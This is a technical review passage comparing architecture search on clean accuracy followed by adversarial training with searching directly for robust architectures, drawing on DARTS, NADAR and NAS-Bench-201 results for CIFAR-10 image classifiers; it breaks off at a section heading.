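# Clean-accuracy architecture search followed by adversarial training, compared with searching for robust architectures directly

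## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks. The user defines a set of candidate architectures, an algorithm scores some of them, and the user trains the best scorer in full. The score is usually clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. An attacker can still make a network with high clean accuracy misclassify an image by changing the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Architectures found by NAS have this weakness, just as hand-designed ones do.

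The usual remedy is adversarial training, which alters each training image to raise the network's error and then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. Designers can combine it with architecture search in two ways. The two-stage route searches for the architecture with the best clean accuracy and then trains it adversarially. The direct route includes robustness in the search score and adversarially trains the architecture that scores best. The two-stage route is simpler and can start from architectures that earlier searches have already found. The direct route targets the robustness the user wants, but its score either takes more computation or is less exact. The choice depends on whether the architectures that do best on clean images also do best, or nearly best, after adversarial training. Almost all the evidence concerns small images and convolutional networks,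 which process an image by sliding small filters across it.

A network's architecture consists of its operations, connections, depth and width, and its weights are the numbers that training sets. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) writes a network as $f_A(\omega)$, where $A$ is the architecture and $\omega$ is the weights. Adversarial training changes $\omega$ but not $A$, so it cannot repair a bad choice of $A$.

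### Attacks of bounded size

Take an image $x$ with true class $y$ that a network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a nearby image $x' = x + \delta$ that the same network gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attach two further conditions: $x'$ must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and it must be a valid image, with every pixel value in the permitted range. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value:

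$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

This bound says nothing about how many pixels change. All of them may, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Colour values in ordinary image files run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses this limit by default, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, and that results on images this small do not carry over to higher resolutions.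 These objections matter more for deployment than for comparing two architectures under the same test, and most of this literature uses the limit for such comparisons.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a 3% change can be enough to fool a network. Suppose the model multiplies $n$ input values by $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on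 them.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies that reasoning to the loss $L$, the number that measures how wrong a network's output is:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and takes a single step of the full permitted size, so it needs one gradient computation per image. On handwritten digits, with a much larger limit of 0.25, FGSM made one standard-trained network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

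A single long step is the best possible one only if the loss is a straight slope over the whole permitted region, and in a deep network it generally is not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid pixel range. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region.

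In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points with very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against increasingly strong attacks, all with a perturbation limit of eight levels. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

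Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computing exact robustness is usually intractable, as Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) note in *NERO-Net*, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might have caused the network to misclassify some of these. The way the score is calculated also varies. The search score in NERO-Net divides this count by the number of images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives a higher figure than dividing by all test images.

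Plain PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein identified two causes: the fixed step size, which the attacker has to guess, and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. On one published defence, the gradient vanished almost everywhere. PGD began to succeed after Croce and Hein divided the network's outputs by a constant.

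Their answer was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, run on cross-entropy;
- the same automatic PGD run on a loss that rescaling the outputs does not affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a gradient-based attack of a different design;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times.

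An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible. The ten RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* (2026) examined have robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

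### Training against the attack

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst within the limit. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem over the whole distribution of images. For a finite training set of $N$ examples, in the form that *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses, it reads

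$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\substack{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \\ x_i+\delta_i \in [0,1]^d}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces.

One training step in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
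2. Move each image to a random point within eight levels of the original.
3. Hold the weights still and take seven PGD steps of two levels each, projecting after every step.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Change the weights to lower that loss, discard the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

The attack must be rerun at each training step because the weights have changed and old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network. The seven extra gradient computations make adversarial training require much more compute than standard training.

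Steps 4 and 5 treat the altered images as fixed data, although the images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because common network operations are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

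Their experiments also gave a reason to doubt that clean accuracy is enough to judge an architecture. When they trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks learned nothing useful and assigned every image to one class, even though the same networks could become accurate classifiers under standard training. Larger networks did learn from adversarial training, and the adversarial loss kept falling as capacity grew. It is harder to tell whether a similar gap exists among the much better architectures near the top of a search, and the choice between the two approaches depends on the answer.

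The attack used in training also affects robustness. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at a large perturbation limit overfitted to that attack and showed no resistance to PGD. Comparing two architectures adversarially trained with different recipes therefore cannot show which architecture is more robust.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The wide residual network (a network with shortcuts around groups of layers) used for the figures above reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with standard-trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy. A conventional search uses an architecture's clean accuracy after standard training, not its clean accuracy after adversarial training.

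### How an architecture search works

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the algorithm may select, and common ones hold anything from a few thousand candidates to more than $10^{20}$. The search strategy decides which candidates to examine, and may sample at random, mutate the best candidates found so far, or follow a gradient. The third part, performance estimation, estimates how good a candidate would be, preferably without training it in full. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a more recent survey, keeps the same division. The two-stage and direct routes differ in how they score candidates, and in principle they can use the same search space and strategy.

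Most search spaces in this literature consist of cells. A cell is a small graph whose nodes hold intermediate versions of the image data and whose edges apply operations to them. The search chooses the cell, and a fixed outer skeleton stacks copies of it into a full network. In NAS-Bench-201, a widely used space, the cell has four nodes and six edges, and each edge takes one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes the data on unchanged, or nothing. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct ones. This is few enough that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained them all in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*. The cell space of DARTS, a search method described below, is too large for that. White and colleagues put it at $10^{18}$ architectures.

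Early searches trained thousands of candidates separately from scratch. A supernet avoids this by combining all the candidates as sub-networks of one large network, so a single training run gives weights to all of them. To score a candidate, the algorithm switches off the rest of the supernet and tests what remains with the inherited weights. Adding operations to the search space increases the compute needed to train the supernet in proportion, while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

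The saving rests on the assumption that candidates rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite studies for and against this assumption and report that it is hard to predict when it will hold. A search with a supernet may therefore miss the best architecture, whether it is searching for clean accuracy or robustness.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice of operations itself something that gradient descent can handle. Picking one operation per edge is a discrete decision, with no gradient to follow. DARTS replaces it by a weighted mixture of all the operations in the menu $\mathcal{O}$:

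$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x).$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers $\alpha$ into positive shares that add up to one. If an edge had three operations with $\alpha$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A small change in $\alpha$ now makes a small change in the output, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the architecture.

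The search becomes an optimisation on two levels:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\mathrm{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\mathrm{train}}(w, \alpha).$$

The lower level fits the weights $w$ to the training data for a given architecture, and the upper level adjusts $\alpha$ to reduce the loss on separate validation data. Solving the lower level completely before every update of $\alpha$ would take far too long, so DARTS approximates $w^*(\alpha)$ by a single gradient step from the current weights and alternates between the two updates. Liu and colleagues knew of no guarantee that this converges, but in practice it did with suitable step sizes.

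At the end of the search, DARTS reduces the mixture to the two strongest operations for each node of a convolutional cell, each from a different earlier node. It then discards the weights from the search and trains the resulting network from scratch. Training from scratch makes the two-stage route natural, because a user can replace the standard training used by Liu and colleagues with adversarial training.

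### The two routes and selection loss

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the search space. For each architecture $a$ in it, let $C(a)$ be its clean accuracy after standard training, and let $R(a)$ be its robust accuracy after adversarial training, with one training recipe, one attack and one limit for all candidates. The two-stage route selects

$$a_{\mathrm{clean}} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} C(a),$$

and the direct route selects

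$$a_{\mathrm{robust}} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R(a) \quad \text{or, more often,} \quad \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \hat{R}(a),$$

where $\hat{R}$ is some estimate of $R$. Both winners then go through the same adversarial training, and the comparison is between their values of $R$.

The search estimates $R$ because $R$ contains its own nested problem. Finding the best architecture requires finding the best weights for each candidate, which in turn requires finding the worst perturbation of each training image. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shortened the calculation by adversarially training a supernet and then briefly fine-tuning candidates drawn from it. Mok and colleagues avoided adversarial training during the search by scoring candidates on a property of their weights after standard training.

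Published direct searches also differ in what they maximise. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes several that optimise clean and adversarial accuracy together. The general objective in Gambella and colleagues' survey also combines the two and sets a minimum for each. Such a search may reject the most robust candidate because its clean accuracy is too low.

Selection loss is the robust accuracy that a user gives up by taking the clean winner:

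$$\text{selection loss} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} R(a) - R(a_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

It can't be negative, and it is zero when the clean winner is also the most robust candidate. Three invented architectures with made-up numbers illustrate this.

| Invented architecture | Clean accuracy after standard training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 48.0% |
| B | 94.6% | 51.0% |
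| C | 93.0% | 49.5% |

The two-stage route selects A, which reaches 48.0% after adversarial training. The best available architecture, B, reaches 51.0%, so the selection loss is 3.0 percentage points. A direct search that scored architectures perfectly would select B. With a poor estimate, it might select C, which is 1.5 points below B, and with a worse one it might still select A. A direct search therefore improves robustness only if its own errors lower accuracy by less than the selection loss it avoids.

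If A and B instead exchanged their robust accuracies, the clean order would still be A, B, C, and the robust order would be A, C, B. The two rankings would still disagree, but the selection loss would be zero, because only first place counts and A is first in both. In a large search space, two rankings may also agree almost everywhere but differ among the top few candidates, so the selection loss can be above zero. Rank correlations between clean and robust accuracy, which several groups have measured, are therefore only indirect evidence about selection loss.

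Real gaps can be much smaller than the invented one. In Wu and colleagues' set of 6,466 adversarially trained architectures, the one with the highest average robust accuracy scored 48.2% on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. A simple local search guided by clean accuracy found architectures that averaged 47.8% over 100 runs, and the same search guided by accuracy under PGD averaged 48.1%. These results only approximate selection loss, because the benchmark's clean accuracies come from networks that had already been adversarially trained, whereas the two-stage route has to choose an architecture before adversarial training.

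## Choosing an architecture on clean accuracy and hardening it afterwards

DARTS, which was designed for clean images, is the usual example of the two-stage approach. Several groups have adversarially trained its CIFAR-10 architecture.

### From the search to the hardened network

With DARTS, the procedure has five steps.

1. **Search.** Liu and colleagues set aside half of the CIFAR-10 training images as validation data. The supernet is a small stack of 8 cells with 16 channels (parallel feature maps) at the start. The search runs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and takes about a day on one GPU.
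2. **Choose among runs.** They repeat the search four times from different random seeds, train each resulting cell from scratch for 100 epochs, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
3. **Discard the weights.** Only the design of the cell survives.
4. **Enlarge.** They build a network of 20 cells with 36 starting channels, which has about 3.3 million weights.
5. **Train.** Liu and colleagues trained this network on clean images for 600 epochs and reached a test error of 2.76%. The two-stage route puts adversarial training here instead.

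A typical recipe for the final adversarial training comes from Mok and colleagues. They attack every training image with seven PGD steps of 0.01 each, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and limit the total change to each pixel to 8/255 (about 0.031). Seven steps are enough to cross the permitted range from one side to the other. Training lasts 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) uses the same recipe.

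The search therefore evaluates a cell in a network that differs from the final one in both size and training. The difference in size may matter little. When Liu and colleagues searched with 20 cells, cutting the channels to 6 so that the supernet fitted in memory, the cell they found had a slightly higher error, 2.88%. Direct searches often change the network's size too. Ou and colleagues, for example, also search with 8 cells and build the final network from 20. The two-stage route differs from direct search in that it switches from clean to adversarial training.

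### Fresh weights or clean-trained weights

"Starting from a clean-searched network" can mean keeping only the architecture and giving it new random weights, as in the steps above, or keeping the weights from standard training and continuing with adversarial training. The second option is appealing because clean-trained networks are easy to download. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all the widely used models in public repositories have had no robust training.

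A period of clean training before adversarial training can help if it is short enough. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) saved adversarial examples from early in a network's adversarial training and tested the fully trained network on them. It classified them almost as well as clean images, so the computationally intensive early attacks had contributed little to its training. They then trained on clean images first and switched to adversarial ones when the training loss levelled off. On CIFAR-10, this cut the training time of a wide residual network from 14.7 to 7.8 hours. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 48.5% to 49.7%, and its clean accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.9%. On the same test, the smaller ResNet-18 gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy, while ResNet-50 gained 0.1 points, or lost 0.7 when training stopped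 early.

Both clean and robust accuracy were lower when the switch to adversarial training came after the first drop in the learning rate. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a fully converged clean network is not a usable starting point for adversarial training, because a network that has settled under a low learning rate can no longer adapt. But a late switch also leaves fewer epochs for adversarial training, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of shorter adversarial training.

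Ngnawé and colleagues adapted six pretrained networks to new tasks, such as telling aircraft models apart, using five datasets. Training often failed when they kept the attack at full strength throughout. On aircraft, with an attack limit of 4/255, a Swin transformer (an attention-based image model) with clean-trained weights reached only 7.7% clean accuracy. It reached 73.8%, and 32.0% under attack, when they used clean images for the first 12 of 50 epochs, raised the limit gradually until epoch 37, and then held it constant. Switching abruptly from clean images to full-strength attacks was unstable unless the switch came early. A Swin transformer that had undergone adversarial training before the transfer was more robust, with 49.9% accuracy under attack on the same task and gradual schedule. All these experiments used pretrained weights, so we can't tell from them whether random weights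 would have done better. The datasets are also small, which favours pretraining.

Three narrower results favour fresh or already hardened weights:

- *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stalled at large perturbation limits. Starting from clean-trained weights did not help, but starting from weights hardened at 8/255 made training possible at 16/255 and 32/255.
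- In *Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021), networks drawn from a supernet did better on both clean and adversarial images when they started from random weights than when they inherited the supernet's. The inherited weights may simply have been poor, since training lasted only 20 epochs.
- For networks that estimate depth from a single photograph, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) found more robustness after training from scratch than after fine-tuning, especially against strong attacks. The error on clean images was somewhat higher, 2.47 against 2.16.

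In none of these experiments was a clean-searched architecture adversarially trained from both clean-trained and fresh weights with the same training budget. Fresh weights are the safer default, and a short phase of clean training first is a reasonable way to save time. In the published comparisons of DARTS with other architectures, the networks are trained from scratch, so the results reflect the architecture and not weights learned in clean training.

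### Attacks on undefended networks

One argument against the two-stage route is that clean-searched networks are unusually easy to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence, from attacks on hand-designed and automatically found networks after standard training only. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the five hand-designed networks kept between 20.0% and 26.2% accuracy, while none of the five searched networks exceeded 11.1%. For example, DARTS kept 7.09%, compared with 24.27% for ResNet-18, a common hand-designed residual network. The searched networks were all more accurate on clean images.

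The weaker FGSM attack produced a different ranking. DARTS kept 58.53% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 52.43%, and four of the five searched networks beat every hand-designed one. An undefended network's score therefore depends heavily on the strength of the attack. With enough attack steps, the scores may not distinguish between networks, since Mok and colleagues evaluated their undefended networks under FGSM because accuracy under PGD was close to zero.

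Devaguptapu and colleagues also drew cells at random from the DARTS search space. Over four runs, networks built from these cells averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. This average was twice that of the cell DARTS selected, although clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower. The researchers concluded that the weakness came from existing search methods rather than the search space. If robustness without adversarial training carried over to adversarially trained networks, this would be a serious objection to searching on clean accuracy.

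However, Devaguptapu and colleagues did not train every architecture the same way. They used pretrained models where these existed and otherwise trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. When Mok and colleagues gave every architecture the same standard training, the FGSM gap disappeared. DARTS scored 50.56% and ResNet-18 scored 50.71%. At least some of the difference in the earlier study may therefore come from training.

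On ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that hand-designed networks were more robust under every attack. That lead comes from two networks in the DenseNet family, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Under PGD, DenseNet-169 kept 10.5% accuracy and DenseNet-121 kept 6.9%. The best searched network in the main comparison, ProxylessNAS, kept 6.5%, ahead of ResNet-50 at 4.7% and ResNet-18 at 2.4%. In a separate test of network size, EfficientNet-B4, a scaled-up version of a small network found by architecture search, kept 17.0%, more than any hand-designed network.

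The ImageNet figures are also hard to interpret because they count an image as correct if the true class is among the network's top five predictions. ResNet-18's accuracy was 21.7% under AutoPGD, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack. That is nine times its accuracy under plain PGD, although AutoPGD should be the stronger attack. This may be because an attack designed only to make the top prediction wrong can leave the true class among the other four.

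### The order after hardening

Mok and colleagues used the recipe described above to harden four of the architectures that Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked. The table combines the CIFAR-10 results from both studies. P-DARTS is a later variant of DARTS that also searches on clean accuracy. All the attacks have a limit of 8/255.

| Architecture | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, 10-step PGD | Hardened, 20-step PGD |
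|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 58.53% | 7.09% | 50.45% |
| P-DARTS | 58.67% | 9.31% | 51.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.43% | 24.27% | 45.86% |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.94% | 24.06% | 50.49% |

Before adversarial training, DARTS is 17 points less accurate than ResNet-18 under PGD. Afterwards, it is 4.6 points more accurate under PGD and 3.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. DenseNet-121 also starts 17 points ahead of DARTS, but the two are level after adversarial training.

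Robustness tests run after standard training and after adversarial training measure different weights. Standard training has no term that penalises sensitivity to small changes to the image. An architecture may allow many settings of the weights that classify clean images well, and standard training can easily end on one that an attacker can exploit. The undefended score describes only that setting. A user who adversarially trains the network from scratch never uses those weights, and needs to know how good the weights found by adversarial training will be.

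A network with no robustness after standard training can still become robust through adversarial training. *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a wide residual network has 0.00% accuracy under both FGSM and PGD after standard training. After adversarial training, the same architecture's accuracy under twenty-step PGD is 45.84%, which matches the result of Mądry and colleagues. Similarly, RobNet-free, an architecture from Guo and colleagues' direct search, was the weakest of the seven undefended networks that Mok and colleagues tested under FGSM, at 36.99%, but the second most robust after hardening, at 52.09%.

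Undefended scores can still help identify architectures that will remain weak after hardening. Mok and colleagues also report both kinds of score for twelve architectures from the DARTS search space. The four that scored below 30% under FGSM when undefended also had the four lowest scores after hardening, between 46.2% and 46.8%. The other eight reached between 48.4% and 53.7%. But the weak four were also the smallest and the least accurate on clean images, so a search on clean accuracy would have been unlikely to choose them. Among the other eight, the undefended score is little help in predicting the order after hardening.

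The reversal depends on which architectures are compared and how they are trained. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights and DARTS has 3.3 million, but Ou and colleagues list only 38 million operations per image for ResNet-18, against 547 million for DARTS. DARTS's extra computation may explain some of the lead it gains, but it can't explain all of it, since DenseNet-121 matches DARTS with 60 million operations.

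Li and colleagues list hardened DARTS at 44.91% under twenty-step PGD, slightly below the 45.84% of the wide residual network, which has 14 times as many weights. Their figure for DARTS is also 5.5 points lower than the one from Mok and colleagues, although both groups hardened it with seven-step PGD. This difference is larger than DARTS's lead over ResNet-18. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that robustness is much more sensitive than researchers had thought to basic settings such as the training schedule and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Ou and colleagues report figures for DARTS and ResNet-18 that are identical to those of Mok and colleagues in every column, so they are probably not a second measurement.

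The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from one group's training runs. It is enough to show that a poor undefended score is no reason to reject an architecture, but not that clean-searched architectures generally harden better than hand-designed ones.

### NADAR: adding a robust part to an accurate network

Li and colleagues proposed neural architecture dilation for adversarial robustness (NADAR), which keeps an already accurate network as a backbone and searches only for an addition to it. This approach falls between hardening the existing architecture unchanged and searching for a new one.

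They divide the backbone into blocks, each a run of layers that work at the same image resolution, and attach one searched cell to each block. The outputs of the block and the cell are added together:

$$z^{(l)} = f_b^{(l)}\big(z^{(l-1)}\big) + f_d^{(l)}\big(z^{(l-1)}, z^{(l-2)}\big).$$

Here $z^{(l)}$ is the output of stage $l$, $f_b^{(l)}$ is the backbone block and $f_d^{(l)}$ is the added cell, which also receives the output from two stages back. The search adjusts the architecture $\alpha_d$ of the added cells to solve

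$$\min_{\alpha_d}\; L^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\mathrm{val}}(f_{\mathrm{hyb}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^{\mathrm{std}}_{\mathrm{val}}(f_{\mathrm{hyb}}) \le L^{\mathrm{std}}_{\mathrm{val}}(f_{\mathrm{bck}}),$$

where $f_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ is the combined network and $f_{\mathrm{bck}}$ is the backbone alone. The combined network should have the lowest possible loss under attack without a higher loss than the backbone on clean images. A further term can penalise additions that need a lot of computation. During the search, the backbone learns from clean images while the added cells learn to resist attacks. Li and colleagues then build the combined network and train all of it with seven-step PGD.

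They support the constraint on clean loss with a bound for classification into two classes. If $h_b$ and $h_d$ are the scores from the backbone and the addition, and the sign of their sum gives the class, then

$$R_{\mathrm{std}}(h_b + h_d) \le R_{\mathrm{std}}(h_b) + \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-h_b(x)\,h_d(x)}\big],$$

where $R_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the error rate on clean images. The last term is small when the two parts agree confidently. The bound explains the aim better than it guarantees the result: an addition that always outputs zero leaves the error unchanged, but makes the last term equal to one, so the bound then allows any error rate at all.

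On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the wide residual network with 46.2 million weights as the backbone. The more robust of their two additions, with 4.4 million weights, raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 45.84% to 53.43% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.25% to 86.23%. The smaller addition, with 3.6 million weights, was 0.59 points less robust. Ou and colleagues list NADAR at 4.4 million weights, which leaves out the backbone, but any comparison of sizes has to include it.

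Most of the gain seems to come from how Li and colleagues chose the addition, rather than from extra capacity alone. When they searched for the addition with a single adversarial objective for the whole network, the resulting network reached only 45.97% after the same final training, about the same as the backbone alone. Giving the backbone and the addition separate objectives raised this to 48.53%, and constraining the clean loss as well raised it to 53.18%.

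The benefit was much smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Li and colleagues applied the additions found on CIFAR-10 to a ResNet-50 backbone, and robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose only from 22.16% to 22.70%. Both backbones were hand-designed. The method could also extend an architecture found by searching for clean accuracy, such as DARTS, but these experiments did not test this.

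## How well clean accuracy predicts robustness after hardening

The comparisons so far cover only a few architectures. A stronger test is to train every architecture in a search space once on clean images and once with adversarial training, then compare the two rankings. This is possible for the 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201 because separate groups have published both sets of results.

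### Two datasets on the same architectures

Wu and colleagues call their set of adversarially trained networks NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each architecture on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and on ImageNet-16-120 (120 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels). With three random seeds for each combination, they trained about 58,000 networks. Every network was trained for 50 epochs, with seven PGD steps of 2/255 each and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Differences in training, which made the earlier comparisons hard to interpret, therefore can't explain why one architecture beats another here. But Mok and colleagues trained for four times as many epochs, so the accuracies in the two studies are not comparable.

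After training, Gambella and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and twenty-step PGD at perturbation limits of 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255. Researchers with a new search method can look up the results for each architecture it proposes instead of training it themselves. Gambella and colleagues describe the benchmark as a common evaluation framework for future work on robust search.

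Most published analysis uses PGD, which can overstate robustness. Wu and colleagues checked this on five architectures by also running the gradient-free Square Attack at 3/255. PGD was the stronger attack on four of them. On the fifth, a very sparse network, accuracy was 45.3% under PGD and 44.3% under Square Attack. That network is far from the top of the ranking, so the error would hardly affect a search for the best architecture.

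In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), Jung, Lukasik and Keuper report the matching figures for undefended networks. They attacked the same 6,466 architectures after standard training only. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023), which uses their dataset, lists the attacks as FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD and Square Attack.

### Rank correlations on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues compared the two datasets with the Spearman coefficient, which measures how far two lists agree on order and ignores the size of the gaps. Rank $n$ architectures on each of two measures, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of architecture $i$. If there are no ties,

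$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The invented architectures A, B and C, used earlier to illustrate selection loss, rank 1, 2, 3 on clean accuracy and 3, 1, 2 on robust accuracy. The squared rank differences are 4, 1 and 1, so $r_S = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

The table shows how well three scores from standard-trained networks predict the ranking of the same architectures after adversarial training. All attacks have a perturbation limit of 8/255.

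| Score after standard training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

For standard-trained networks, clean accuracy is the best of the three predictors of which architecture will be most robust after adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD attack is a much worse predictor, even though the final test uses PGD. Wu and colleagues emphasise the low PGD figure and warn that an architecture chosen from the undefended dataset may not be robust after adversarial training. However, the same table gives 0.970 for clean accuracy, which favours the two-stage route because it selects architectures by clean accuracy.

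The correlation between clean accuracy and robustness has little room to improve. Among adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.985 with PGD accuracy. The same architectures' clean accuracies after standard and adversarial training correlate at 0.977.

Undefended FGSM accuracy provides some information about robustness after hardening that clean accuracy lacks. The published coefficients imply a partial rank correlation of about 0.66 between undefended FGSM accuracy and hardened PGD accuracy, with clean accuracy held constant. A search that combined clean accuracy with undefended FGSM accuracy might therefore rank candidates slightly better than one that used clean accuracy alone.

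These coefficients are for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues found that architectures ranked similarly by robust accuracy on all three datasets, so the relationship with clean accuracy may also hold on the other two. However, all three datasets use very small images.

### Why undefended PGD accuracy predicts so little

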